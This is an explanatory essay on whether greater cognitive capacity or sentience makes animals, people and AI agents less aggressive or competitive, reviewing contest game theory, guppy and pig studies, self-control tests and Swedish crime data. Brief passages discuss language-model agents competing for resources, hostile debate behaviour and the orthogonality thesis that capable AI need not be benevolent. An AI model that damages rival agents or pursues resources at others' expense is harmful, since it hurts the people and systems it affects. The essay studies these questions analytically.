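# Does greater cognitive capacity reduce aggression and competitive drive in animals and artificial agents?

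## The assumption and what it would mean for it to be true

Animals compete for food, mates, territory and rank, and some of that competition ends in fighting. Biologists have long asked why some species and individuals fight more than others, and intelligence is one possible explanation. The same question now applies to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Many of them run on large language models, systems that learn to predict text and can then bargain, bid and plan in words. When several agents pursue the same limited resource, they may compete for it and also damage each other.

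People often assume that minds which think more, or feel more, are less aggressive and less competitive. That sounds like one claim, but it contains four:

- Agents with more cognitive capacity fight less.
- Agents with more cognitive capacity have a weaker competitive drive.
- Agents with more sentience fight less.
- Agents with more sentience have a weaker competitive drive.

Any of these could be true while the other three are false. For example, two supermarket chains might never sue each other but still match each other's price cuts, hire away each other's managers, and lease the empty lots beside each other's new stores to block expansion. Counting lawsuits would make them look peaceful even though they compete fiercely for market share. If they never sue because their excellent lawyers know that a lawsuit would cost more than it could win, good judgement has removed the fights without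 reducing the rivalry, and may even have freed some money for it. So evidence that clever agents fight less isn't evidence that they compete less. It doesn't settle much about sentience either, since a board can forecast its rival's moves well without minding when the rival's staff lose their jobs.

For any of the four to be useful as a prediction, the thinking or feeling must also be what causes the gentleness. A species might be both clever and peaceful because of how it raises its young, and an AI system might be both capable and polite because its developer paid to develop both traits. The correlation would be real in each case, but making a new mind cleverer would not make it gentler.

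### Cognitive capacity and sentience

According to Healy (2018), most researchers on animal minds use Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* uses it too. Shettleworth, a specialist in animal behaviour, defines cognition as all the ways in which animals take in, process, store and act on information, which is broad enough to include a bee remembering a flower. Cognitive capacity is how well an agent learns, remembers, plans, infers and controls its own actions.

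The direct way to measure cognitive capacity in animals is to set them tasks. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) describe giving wild Australian magpies four tasks. In one, the bird had to learn an association, and in another, to reverse one. The other two tested spatial memory and inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back a strong but unhelpful response. Scores on such tasks can be misleading because other factors can affect them. A hungry bird may try harder, and *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* lists motivation, persistence and earlier experience among these factors.

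Testing hundreds of species this way would take a very long time, so many comparative studies use brain size as a stand-in, often relative to body size. Ashton and colleagues call the link between brain anatomy and cognition highly contentious, and note that some researchers prefer to count neurons. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reviews another option, counting clever behaviour in the wild, such as tool use, deception or new ways of getting food.

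Researchers usually estimate cognitive capacity in people from intelligence test scores, and in software from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that many systems attempt. For software they also use model size (the number of adjustable values inside the model) and length of reasoning (how much text the model produces on the way to an answer), though these measure the resources used for thinking rather than its quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on how such systems behave, mentions settings in which enhanced reasoning lowered performance. It also treats behaviour as dependent on the whole set-up, so a model with memory and tools may be a more capable agent than the same model alone.

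*Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) distinguishes a wide sense of sentience, the capacity for any subjective experience, from a narrow one, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The narrow sense is the one that matters for aggression, because the usual argument that feeling makes a mind gentler is about pain, fear and sympathy. That argument would not apply to a creature that saw colours but felt nothing about them.

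Nobody can measure sentience directly. Researchers can ask people what they feel, but with animals they have to look for signs. *Sentience Matters* summarises eight that Jonathan Birch and colleagues set out in a report for the London School of Economics. Some are anatomical, such as having nociceptors (nerve endings that respond to injury) connected to brain regions that integrate information. Others are behavioural, such as protecting a wound or weighing a threat against a reward. Browning and Birch relay an objection to this kind of evidence from the biologist Marian Dawkins, who argues that humans have some emotional reactions without being conscious of them, so finding such a reaction in an animal doesn't show that the animal feels it.

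For software, it is unclear even what would count as a sign of feeling. A program has no nociceptors, and a language model that writes "that hurts" learned from text in which people often write the same words. The two claims about sentience are also harder to test than whether an animal feels anything, which is what the eight criteria address. The claims are about feeling *more*, which might mean stronger feelings or a wider range of them. A test would have to specify which, and there is no accepted scale for either.

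### Aggression and competitive drive

Psychologists usually include intention in their definition of human aggression. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* defines it as behaviour towards another with the intention to cause harm that the other wants to avoid. Intentions are hard to establish in a crab and perhaps harder in a program, so a definition that covers animals, people and software has to leave them out. Under such a definition, aggression is behaviour that harms or threatens another agent. For artificial agents, it is a choice that damages or disables another agent.

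Field biologists often record agonism, a category broader than aggression that includes attacks, threats, submission and displacement (one animal walks up and the other gives way). Their counts of agonism may therefore rise while attacks fall, for example if a troop of monkeys starts settling its disputes by threat and retreat.

Aggression also has reactive and proactive forms. Reactive aggression is an angry or fearful response to provocation or threat, while proactive aggression is planned as a means to a goal. In the playground examples from *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression*, a child who hits back after being teased is reactive, and a child who uses force to dominate the others is proactive. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham holds that the two forms have distinct neurobiology. He uses the distinction to explain self-domestication, in which a species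 evolves lower reactive aggression without humans breeding it. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he adds that nobody knows whether or how low reactive aggression relates to proactive aggression.

*Maladaptive Aggression* describes the two kinds of aggression as partly overlapping and reports criticism of treating them as mutually exclusive. A man who is insulted on Monday and calmly plans revenge for Friday fits both descriptions. The distinction is still useful because cognitive capacity could plausibly have opposite effects on the two: self-control would restrain an outburst, while skill at planning would make a planned attack more likely to succeed.

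A standard measure of aggression in animals is the resident-intruder test. In *Sexual dimorphism in ritualized agonistic behaviour, fighting ability and contest costs*, researchers let a lighter, unfamiliar pig into a resident pig's home area and timed how long it took for either pig to attack. They stopped at the first bite, or after five minutes without an attack, and repeated the test the next day with a different intruder. For people, researchers use questionnaires. The University of Coimbra's *Reactive-Proactive Aggression Questionnaire* page describes one with eleven items on reactive aggression and twelve on proactive aggression. Respondents answer each item with never, sometimes or often.

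Measures of aggression in artificial agents are newer and less precise. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers prompted language models to compete in debates, then scored the text for aggressiveness, incendiary tone, puffery (inflated claims) and sycophancy. Hostile wording is at most a threat, and a model that produces it may never go as far as disabling another agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models can describe the right move in a game and then fail to make it, which is a reason to observe what a model does as well as what it writes.

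Competitive drive is the disposition to gain resources, rank or advantage at others' expense, with or without fighting. Animal researchers mostly infer it from which animals get the contested resource. *Novel competition test for food rewards reveals stable dominance status* paired rats and recorded which one ate more pellets or spent longer at the sugar water. Another method is the tube test. In the version used in *Epilepsy and intellectual disability linked protein Shrm4 interaction with GABABRs*, two rats enter opposite ends of a clear tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that makes the other back out wins. Neither rat can injure the other. Primates can also have first claim on food or mates without being challenged, and *Comparative Investigations of Social Context-Dependent Dominance* distinguishes this form of dominance from winning fights.

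These measures don't always agree, even within one species, so a single test is weak evidence of how competitive an animal is. *A Multiparadigm Approach to Characterize Dominance Behaviors* sorts the measures into resource competition and agonistic behaviour, and reports that in one strain of mice, winners of the tube test tended to rank low on the other dominance tests.

Researchers also use questionnaires to measure competitive drive in people, but these can easily confuse it with aggression. The Revised Competitiveness Index, used in *Using cognitive modeling to examine the effects of competition*, has 14 items. Nine are about enjoying competition, but the other five include "I try to avoid arguments", which is closer to aggression than to competitive drive. Economists prefer to observe people's choices. In *Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming*, participants who were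 about to add up two-digit numbers chose between a fixed sum for each correct answer and a higher sum that they would receive only if they beat the rest of their group.

That choice captures something the rat tests miss. A rat that eats more of the pellets may want them more, or it may just be better at getting them. Any measure that relies on winning risks the same confusion, which is a particular problem here because a more capable agent will tend to win more even if its drive hasn't changed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) partly addresses this by running models through 38 games and measuring competitive skill and cooperation separately. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents see how many of them tried to use a limited resource in recent rounds, forecast the next round's demand,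 and then either try for the resource or hold off. The researchers therefore observe demand for the resource rather than attacks.

### Three different comparisons

"More cognitive capacity" can refer to three different comparisons. A biologist can compare species, plotting brain size against fighting in chimpanzees, baboons and lemurs. She can compare individuals of one species and ask whether the magpies that learn fastest attack their neighbours least. Or she can follow one magpie as it learns and see whether it becomes less aggressive.

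The three need different data. Comparisons between species often treat differences between individuals as noise, as Ashton and colleagues note, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes how researchers pool a sample's scores to represent the whole species. Following individuals requires repeated testing, as when Ashton and colleagues gave young magpies their four tasks at 100, 200 and 300 days after the birds left the nest.

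A finding from one comparison need not hold in another. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate this with coffee. Coffee might make every person more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most might be less neurotic than the rest, because relaxed people worry less about their health and so drink more of it. A real example comes from mental tests, where faster people are generally also more accurate, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Kievit and colleagues conclude that a group pattern is certain to hold within individuals only under a very strict condition, roughly that one person varies over time in the same way that people vary from each other. Few data sets are likely to meet this condition.

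Aggression could easily follow this pattern. Cleverer species might fight less than others while, within each species, the cleverest individuals fight more because they pick fights they can win. Someone who had seen only the comparison between species would then wrongly conclude that cleverer individuals fight less.

The rough counterparts for software are comparisons between different companies' models, between models in one family, and of a single model before and after further training (or with less and more room to reason). Comparing companies is especially risky, because capability and training change together. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares aggressive and cooperative strategies written by models from several providers. It acknowledges that its design cannot separate how a model makes strategies from its provider's choices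 about alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. The prediction that a system will grow gentler as it grows more capable is about one system over time, so a comparison across species doesn't support it on its own.

### Who relies on the assumption and who rejects it

Few people state all four claims. They usually make the related claim that intelligence brings morality or kindness, which would presumably reduce aggression.

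Much of the public seems inclined to accept this assumption. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people infer from a machine's intelligence that it both understands moral norms and is motivated to act on them. They cite philosophical support for the idea from Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and from those moral realists who think that to recognise a moral reason is already to be moved by it. *Golden Rule and AGI* suggests that intelligence and empathy may have evolved together in humans and other intelligent animals, and extends the argument to AI. *Solace* says more flatly that brighter minds tend towards compassion. The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that a mind which fully understood others would share their pain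 and so could not wantonly hurt them.

The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three routes from intelligence to good behaviour and find each one insufficient or unlikely unless designers build for it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might surpass humans at moral thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motivations. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, though they are responding to the opposite fear, that clever machines will want to take over.

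## Judging a rival: how better assessment shortens fights

Fighting can leave even the winner wounded or too tired to guard what it has won. An animal that can tell in advance that it will lose is better off walking away.

Biologists study how animals assess rivals in contests, which are disputes between animals over a resource they cannot share. Animals rarely settle contests by physical attack. This puzzled theorists until they applied game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide (Reichert and Quinn, 2017, *Cognition in contests*).

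### Why animals fight less than they could

John Maynard Smith and George Price were the first to use game theory on animal contests, according to Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, an article by the contest researchers Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood. The simplest model in this tradition is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. An animal playing Hawk attacks and keeps attacking until it wins or gets hurt, while one playing Dove displays but retreats from an attack. There are three kinds of meeting:

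- Two Hawks fight. Each has an even chance of gaining V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each averages (V − C)/2.
- A Hawk takes V from a Dove, which leaves unhurt with nothing.
- Two Doves display until one gives up. Each wins half the time, so each averages V/2.

Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10. Two Hawks then average −3 each, and two Doves average 2 each. In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk gets 4 per meeting while the others average 2, so Hawks spread. Doves spread in a population of Hawks, because a lone Dove gets 0 while the others average −3. If a share p of the animals play Hawk, a Hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) and a Dove averages 2(1 − p). The mix settles where these are equal, at p = 0.4.

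So 40% play Hawk, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings become damaging fights. Injuries reduce the average payoff to 1.2, from the 2 it would be if nobody fought.

None of these animals knows anything about its rival. Fights are fairly rare only because the harm from an injury outweighs the benefit of the resource. Animals with no judgement could inherit the same 40% habit, so a species that seldom fights isn't necessarily clever.

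Now suppose that one animal in each meeting is stronger, and that some animals are assessors, which play Hawk when stronger and Dove when weaker. If assessors judge perfectly, they never fight each other, and their average payoff rises to 2. Neither Hawk nor Dove can invade a population of assessors. A Hawk would take 4 from each weaker assessor but have to fight each stronger one, so it would average 0.5 even if it won half of those fights. A Dove would average 1. However, the stronger assessor still takes the resource every time.

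Real judgement is imperfect, so suppose each animal judges correctly with probability q, independently of the other, and follows the same rule as before. The stronger one attacks if it judges correctly (probability q), and the weaker one attacks if it misjudges (probability 1 − q), so the probability that both attack is q(1 − q).

| Chance of judging correctly (q) | Both attack | Stronger takes it unopposed | Weaker takes it unopposed | Neither attacks | Average payoff |
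|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% | 1.55 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |

Poor assessors fight more than animals that don't assess at all (24% versus 16%), and match them only when their assessments are right 80% of the time. This is partly because the decision rule is held fixed, whereas natural selection would probably make bad judges more cautious.

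The table also shows why fewer fights needn't mean less rivalry. Each animal attacks in half of its meetings on average, whatever the value of q. Better judgement makes the two animals less likely to attack *in the same meeting*, and the stronger one takes the resource unopposed more often.

### What the loser has to know

Hawk-Dove treats a contest as a single choice. Real contests go on for a while, and they usually end when the loser decides to leave. Green, Briffa and Cant (2021), in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, describe three models of that decision:

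- In pure self-assessment, an animal carries on until its own costs, such as tiredness, reach the most it will bear. It knows nothing about its rival.
- In cumulative assessment, the animal follows the same rule, but its rival's blows add to the costs. It gives up sooner against a strong rival because it gets hurt faster.
- In mutual assessment, the animal compares its own fighting ability with its rival's and leaves once it judges itself the weaker. It need not calculate anything, and fear of a large opponent might do the job.

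Biologists found in almost every species that contests were shorter when the opponents differed more in size. For years, they took this as evidence that mutual assessment, in which animals compare themselves with their rivals, was nearly universal. Then Elwood and the zoologist Phil Taylor got the same pattern by simulating animals that knew only their own strength. When two animals differ greatly in size, the loser has to be a small one, and small animals give up early whoever they are fighting.

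A better method is to relate contest length to the loser's size and the winner's size separately. If larger winners don't shorten contests, losers are probably ignoring their rivals' size. When researchers reanalysed data on male stalk-eyed flies this way, only the loser's size was related to contest length, although the flies had appeared to compare the long stalks that hold their eyes.

If contests are shorter when the winner is larger, the loser could be using either cumulative or mutual assessment. To tell them apart, researchers can stage contests between animals of equal size. Contests between two large animals should last longer than those between two small ones if each animal is just enduring fatigue and injury, but not if each is comparing itself with its rival.

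Most species that researchers have tested this way use self-assessment, Arnott and Elwood report in Scientific American. A short fight is therefore weak evidence that the loser judged its rival.

Arnott and Elwood find tentative support for the idea that mutual assessment requires greater cognitive capacity. Sea anemones, which have a simple nerve net, seem to use self-assessment, while cuttlefish use mutual assessment. But when hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker seems to assess only itself, while the defender also assesses the attacker. Any crab could be in either role, so cognitive capacity can't fully explain this difference. Reichert and Quinn add that researchers disagree about whether mutual assessment is mentally demanding. It might just be self-assessment with extra sensory information.

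Pigs use mutual assessment, but they need some practice at contests to do it well. Arnott and his colleagues let piglets mingle with another litter before weaning, and those piglets later had shorter contests with strangers. This is some evidence that individual animals can learn to settle disputes faster, which comparisons between species can't show.

Better assessment can also increase fighting, because animals assess the prize as well as the rival. Hermit crabs in poor shells are more likely to escalate when the opponent has a good one. Reichert and Quinn describe a similar result in round gobies, a kind of fish. The value of a resource affected how long the gobies persisted only if they had previous experience of that resource. In the Hawk-Dove game, the equilibrium share of Hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the resource and C is the harm from losing a fight. If C is 10 and animals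 that had valued a resource at 4 learned that it was worth 8, the share of Hawks would rise from 40% to 80%, and fights would rise from 16% of meetings to 64%.

### Remembering who won

An animal that remembers its rivals doesn't have to assess them again at every meeting. A group of ten has 45 possible pairs, so if every pair fought once a week, there would be 45 fights a week. If each animal remembered the results of its fights, there might be only 45 in total. Animals could need even fewer if they can infer that A would beat C when A beats B and B beats C. In principle, nine well-chosen fights would be enough to rank all ten.

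Reichert and Quinn collect many examples of such memory. Territorial animals often respond less aggressively to familiar neighbours than to strangers, which biologists call the dear enemy effect. Iberian wall lizards recognise the scent marks of individual rivals and remember where each rival left them. In one species of hermit crab, losers avoid the crabs that beat them but behave normally towards strangers. Other animals learn by watching contests they take no part in.

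Some ways of judging a rival require very little cognition. Bullfrogs habituate to a neighbour's call from a particular place, meaning that they respond less and less as it is repeated. Snapping shrimp that have lost a contest flee quickly from any shrimp that has won one, even a stranger, so they seem to recognise a type of opponent rather than an individual.

Animals also learn about themselves. In many species, winners tend to keep winning and losers to keep losing. *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) explains both patterns with a model in which each animal revises its estimate of its own strength as it gains experience.

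Such learning can matter more than temperament. For her doctoral thesis, *Affective and cognitive components of agonistic behaviour in pigs*, Lucy Oldham measured how readily pigs attacked an intruder at nine weeks old, then gave each pig two contests, at ten and thirteen weeks. Naturally aggressive pigs became hostile sooner, but the result of a pig's first contest had more influence on whether it started the second. Aggressive pigs also learned from defeat.

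### Guppies bred for large and small brains

Testing directly whether cognitive capacity shortens contests requires animals that differ in cognitive capacity but little else. Researchers in Sweden came close to this by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size.

*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes how researchers bred guppies for large and small brains. They began with three separate groups of 75 pairs. Since they could only weigh a brain after death, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and compared their brains with what their body size would predict. Offspring of the top-scoring quarter of pairs founded the large-brained lines, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded the small-brained lines. The researchers repeated this selection over several generations. By the fifth, the lines differed by about 15% in relative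 brain size and 12% in number of neurons.

The larger brains seem to help the fish with some tasks without making them cleverer in general. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no link between brain size and how the fish learned in a test where the correct answer kept switching.

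Van der Bijl, Buechel and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the social brain hypothesis*, staged contests between pairs of males from these lines. Open aggression between male guppies often comes late and from only one fish, so counting attacks would have been a poor way to tell when a contest was over. The researchers instead tracked the movements of both fish to estimate when one had become dominant. They had predicted that the loser's brain would matter, because the loser ends the contest by giving up.

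Dominance was settled much sooner when the loser had a large brain, but the winner's brain size had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that large-brained males are better at assessing how they are doing and so give up sooner when they are going to lose.

The supplement, *Large brain losers*, gives a baseline estimate of 114.5 for the time to dominance, on the scale used in the analysis. When the loser had a large brain, the estimate was 35.9 lower, a drop of about 31%. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (standard error 13.3, p = 0.008). The researchers repeated the analysis with 45 combinations of technical choices, such as how often to sample the fish's positions. The effect was statistically significant in 36 of them and never reversed.

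The result for winners is less clear. A large-brained winner lowered the estimate by 18.0, with a standard error of 16.6, which is compatible with either no effect or one as large as the loser's. So there is fairly good evidence that large-brained losers give up sooner, but only weak evidence that the loser's brain size is the only one that matters.

Another possible reason large-brained males gave up sooner is that they cared less about winning. In a mating experiment with the same lines, Corral-López and colleagues (2019) found that small-brained males courted more intensively and behaved more aggressively than large-brained ones (*Brain size affects responsiveness in mating behavior to variation in predation pressure*). If large-brained males are less motivated in general, they might quit early without judging their rivals any better. Fight outcomes could separate the two explanations,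 because males that cared less should lose more often to small-brained rivals, while better judgment alone need not make them lose more.

Temperament could also be involved. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (2014), Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues found that large-brained guppies explored more in an unfamiliar tank and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined. It's hard to say how this would affect the result, since a calm fish might leave a losing fight sooner or endure it longer. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* shows that breeding for brain size also changed male ornaments, but this is less of a concern because van der Bijl and colleagues included colour, tail size and body length in their analysis.

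Larger brains didn't help with remembering individuals, though. De Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Individual recognition in guppies does not require large brains*, placed guppies between a tankmate of more than a year and a stranger. Large-brained and small-brained fish spent more time near the tankmate, to an equal degree. Familiarity makes male guppies less aggressive towards each other, so recognising a tankmate seems to reduce fighting just as well in small-brained fish. However, the fish had lived with at most eleven others, and De Meester and colleagues suggest that a bigger brain might help a guppy keep track of a larger group.

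### Learning tests and contests in pigs

Breeding for brain size changes many things at once. Another approach is to test how well individual animals learn and then watch them compete. In *Does cognitive performance predict contest outcome in pigs?* (2024), researchers measured how quickly pigs learned an association and whether they could learn the reverse when the cues were swapped. Each pig then had a contest with an unfamiliar opponent.

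Pigs that managed the reversal were more likely to win than those that failed. How quickly a pig had learned the original task didn't predict whether it won. Weight also mattered, as expected, and mental flexibility seemed to make little difference to a pig that was much heavier than its opponent.

The study found that flexible pigs win more, which doesn't suggest any loss of interest in competing. It did not establish that they judge their rivals differently or settle contests with less effort or injury, and the researchers leave both questions to later work.

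Reichert and Quinn made a similar argument in 2017, suggesting that cognition is often a component of fighting ability, alongside size and strength, and can sometimes outweigh a size advantage. Sticklebacks can learn that a threat display makes an opponent flee. Hermit crabs attack by rapping on an opponent's shell, and they switched to rocking it when researchers prevented them from rapping effectively. In both cases, learning or flexibility gives the animal a better way to pursue a goal it already had.

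### Cheaper contests and competitive drive

A guppy that gives up sooner spends less time fighting and may avoid some injuries, but its rival still becomes dominant. Green and colleagues note that contests leave resources unequally distributed, and a short contest can leave them as unequal as a long one. The loser may even be saving its energy for an opponent it can beat.

To find out whether an animal that gives way wants the resource less, researchers would have to measure how often it starts contests when it is free to avoid them, how hard it works to reach the resource when no rival is there, and whether it still gives way when it meets a weaker rival. The guppy contests can't show how often the fish would choose to start a contest, because the researchers arranged every meeting.

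Cognition might replace competition in at least one case. Reichert and Quinn describe great tits that did badly in contests over food but were more inclined to innovate. These birds survived as well as the better competitors, possibly because they could exploit new kinds of food. If solving problems gave them another way to get food, they had less need to compete. The causation could also run the other way, since losing repeatedly gives a bird reason to try something new.

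A more serious objection is that better judgement might lead to more fights, because animals may challenge more often when challenges are safer. Imagine that an animal can either challenge the owner of a resource under the assessor rule above, or feed elsewhere for a payoff of 1. If each side judges correctly 60% of the time, the average payoff from a challenge is 0.8, so the animal stays away and there are no fights. If each is right 90% of the time, challenges are safer and their average payoff rises to 1.55, so the animal challenges, and 9% of challenges turn into damaging fights.

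Whether this happens in real animals is an open question, but a second pig study provides some evidence. In *Cognitive and non-cognitive factors predict pigs' positions in an aggression social network*, Oldham, Agha and colleagues (2025) taught 175 pigs that a box on one side held food and that approaching the box on the other side set off a fan. They later swapped the sides, and 51 of the 102 pigs that completed this reversal test passed it. They then mixed the pigs into 14 groups of mostly unfamiliar animals, filmed each group for five hours and counted skin wounds over the next two weeks.

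The researchers expected better learners to avoid prolonged or repeated fights and to have fewer wounds, but test performance had no detectable relation to the total amount of agonism a pig was involved in. Pigs that passed the reversal test were involved in more one-sided aggression than those that failed, and a day after mixing they had slightly more wounds on the front of the body (an estimated 81 against 75). They also tended to have decisive fights with more opponents. They beat about 39% of the unfamiliar pigs in their group and lost to about 39%, compared with 31% and 33% for pigs that failed.

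More contests, each with a clear result, are roughly what we would expect if the objection were right. But the differences in wins and losses fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference in one-sided aggression could easily be a fluke. It was the only significant result among the 38 relations the researchers tested between learning and a pig's position in the network of aggression, and chance alone would be expected to produce about two. The study is weak evidence that good learners fight more, but better evidence that they don't fight less.

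Each pig, however, had about one square metre of floor, and Oldham suggests in the thesis that such confinement limits how well any pig can avoid aggression, whatever its cognitive ability.

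## Self-control and foresight: when thinking ahead restrains aggression

An animal may correctly judge that it would win a fight and still do better to avoid it, because some of the harm comes later. Suppose a monkey can snatch a fig worth 3 from a weaker neighbour, but will lose 5 the next day when the neighbour's relatives retaliate. If it counts tomorrow's losses at half their value, the expected loss is 2.5, less than the fig is worth, so it takes the fig, but if it counts them at 80%, the loss is 4 and it leaves the fig alone.

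The monkey wants the fig just as much in both cases. Foresight changes only how much the monkey expects to lose by taking it, so foresight can restrain aggression only when there is a later loss to foresee. If the monkey would lose only 2 because of the relatives, it would attack even if it weighed tomorrow's losses as heavily as today's.

Foreseeing the loss doesn't help a monkey unless it also has the inhibitory control to stop itself from grabbing. But inhibitory control can also help an animal attack. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* gives the example of a stalking wolf, which has to delay its pounce until the prey is close enough to catch.

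### Food tests across 36 species

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues used two tests to compare 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, lemurs, elephants, dogs, parrots and gerbils.

In the A-not-B test, an animal finds food in the same place several times, then watches the experimenter move it. To get the food, the animal has to resist searching the old place. Yong (2014), in *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence*, traces the test to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who played much the same game with babies in the 1950s. Babies under ten months kept looking in the old place.

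In the cylinder test, the animal first learns to reach round the side of an opaque tube for food. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep going round instead of reaching straight for the food it can now see.

Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than brain volume relative to body size. According to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, however, some birds do as well as apes despite having smaller brains. Among primates, species with more varied diets scored higher, but species that live in larger groups did not. Diet and brain volume together accounted for about 82% of the variation in the primates' scores.

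Neither test involves a rival, so both provide little direct evidence about aggression. Species that scored well also had more reports of deception, tool use and innovation, and the link with deception gives little reason to think that restraint in the cylinder task makes an animal gentle.

Robin Dunbar, an Oxford researcher known for linking primate brains to social life, told Yong that these were "straight ecological or foraging tasks and nothing more". He was not surprised that the scores correlated with diet. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but argues that it gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Part of the trouble is that some researchers reserve the term "self-control" for giving up one reward to get a better one at some cost, such as waiting ten minutes for two grapes instead of eating one now. The cylinder task does not fit that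 definition, because an ape that reaches round the cylinder gives up nothing.

### Holding back from a rival

*Self-control has a social role in primates* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) describes field experiments on wild hamadryas baboons, in which males were less willing to challenge a rival for his female if she was showing close interest in him, even when they knew from experience that they could beat him. Dunbar and Shultz also point out that too much aggression can split a group, and its members then lose some of the benefits of living in a large one.

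Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed published scores to find out whether the standard tests capture this kind of restraint. In 18 primate species, A-not-B scores correlated with group size and with how far the group travels in a day, both of which make it harder for a group to stay together, but hardly at all with how much fruit a species eats. Cylinder scores correlated with diet instead, so Dunbar's original objection seems to fit the cylinder test better than the A-not-B test. MacLean's team had found no effect of group size. The two analyses probably disagree because Dunbar and Shultz treated the tests separately and used a different statistical method.

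Even if the new analysis is right, group size is a poor measure of peacefulness. Members of a large group might stay together and still fight every day, and the analysis didn't count attacks. Elephants are also a difficult case, because they form lasting bonds and yet the Asian elephants in MacLean's sample failed the A-not-B test completely. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that this may be because elephant groups often split up and rejoin, so they depend less on everyone staying together.

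It is also unclear whether the tests measure a single ability. Across MacLean's 36 species, cylinder and A-not-B scores were strongly correlated. But *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, which reviews 143 papers, notes that a later analysis of individual animals from the same data found no correlation between inhibitory control tests. A correlation across species need not hold among individuals. Some scores also change over time. Australian magpies that did well as juveniles also did well as adults, but the cylinder scores of North Island robins in New Zealand were not repeatable over a year.

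Only about 4% of the research in the review tested animals' restraint in a social setting. This is a serious gap because the presence of others can weaken restraint. Chimpanzees showed more self-control alone than beside another chimpanzee, and baboons did worse at reversing a learned rule when they had a companion. Tests of animals alone may therefore overstate how well they would restrain themselves in front of a rival.

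The social restraint researchers have observed often looks like caution around a stronger animal. In several primate species, low-ranking individuals wait for a dominant one to leave before they eat, which avoids a fight but doesn't make them any less hungry.

### Intelligence and violent crime in Sweden

In humans, researchers can compare test scores with convictions for violence, as a proxy for violence itself. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, did this for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man took an intelligence test at about 18, scored on a nine-point scale with an average of 5. The researchers then checked court records up to 2009 for violent offences such as assault, robbery and homicide.

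Among the men who had brothers in the study, those with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 on the test and those with at least one averaged 3.8. Across the range of scores, the relation had a coefficient of −0.19. For a man with a 6.6% risk of conviction, the average among full brothers, one extra point on the test would correspond to a risk of about 4.5%.

A bad childhood could explain this if it both lowered a boy's score and made him violent. The researchers adjusted for family income, having a single mother and town size, and the coefficient changed only slightly, to −0.18. But those are crude measures of a childhood, so the researchers also compared brothers. If two brothers grew up in the same home and the one with the lower score is still more likely to have a conviction, whatever they fully share can't explain the difference.

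The coefficient shrank to −0.16 between half-brothers raised apart, −0.13 between half-brothers raised together and −0.10 between full brothers. At −0.10, an extra point would lower the risk from 6.6% to about 5.4%.

Measurement error explains some of that shrinkage. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so luck on the day of the test makes up more of the difference between them, and that luck doesn't predict crime. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, if the test was as reliable as they think, error alone would shrink the coefficient between full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The observed −0.10 is roughly 60% to 70% of that, so something in the brothers' shared upbringing seems to explain part of the link, but more than half of it remains.

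The association that remains when brothers are compared isn't necessarily an effect of intelligence, because brothers also differ in other ways. Full brothers share, on average, only about half of the genes that vary between people, and they probably differ in impulsivity about as much as in intelligence. If the brother with the lower intelligence score is also more impulsive, he might be convicted because of his impulsivity. That would still support the idea that self-control restrains violence, and self-control is part of cognitive capacity. But it would also mean that better reasoning without more self-control would not make a man less violent.

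Convictions are also an imperfect measure of violence. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and fare worse under interrogation, which would exaggerate the link.

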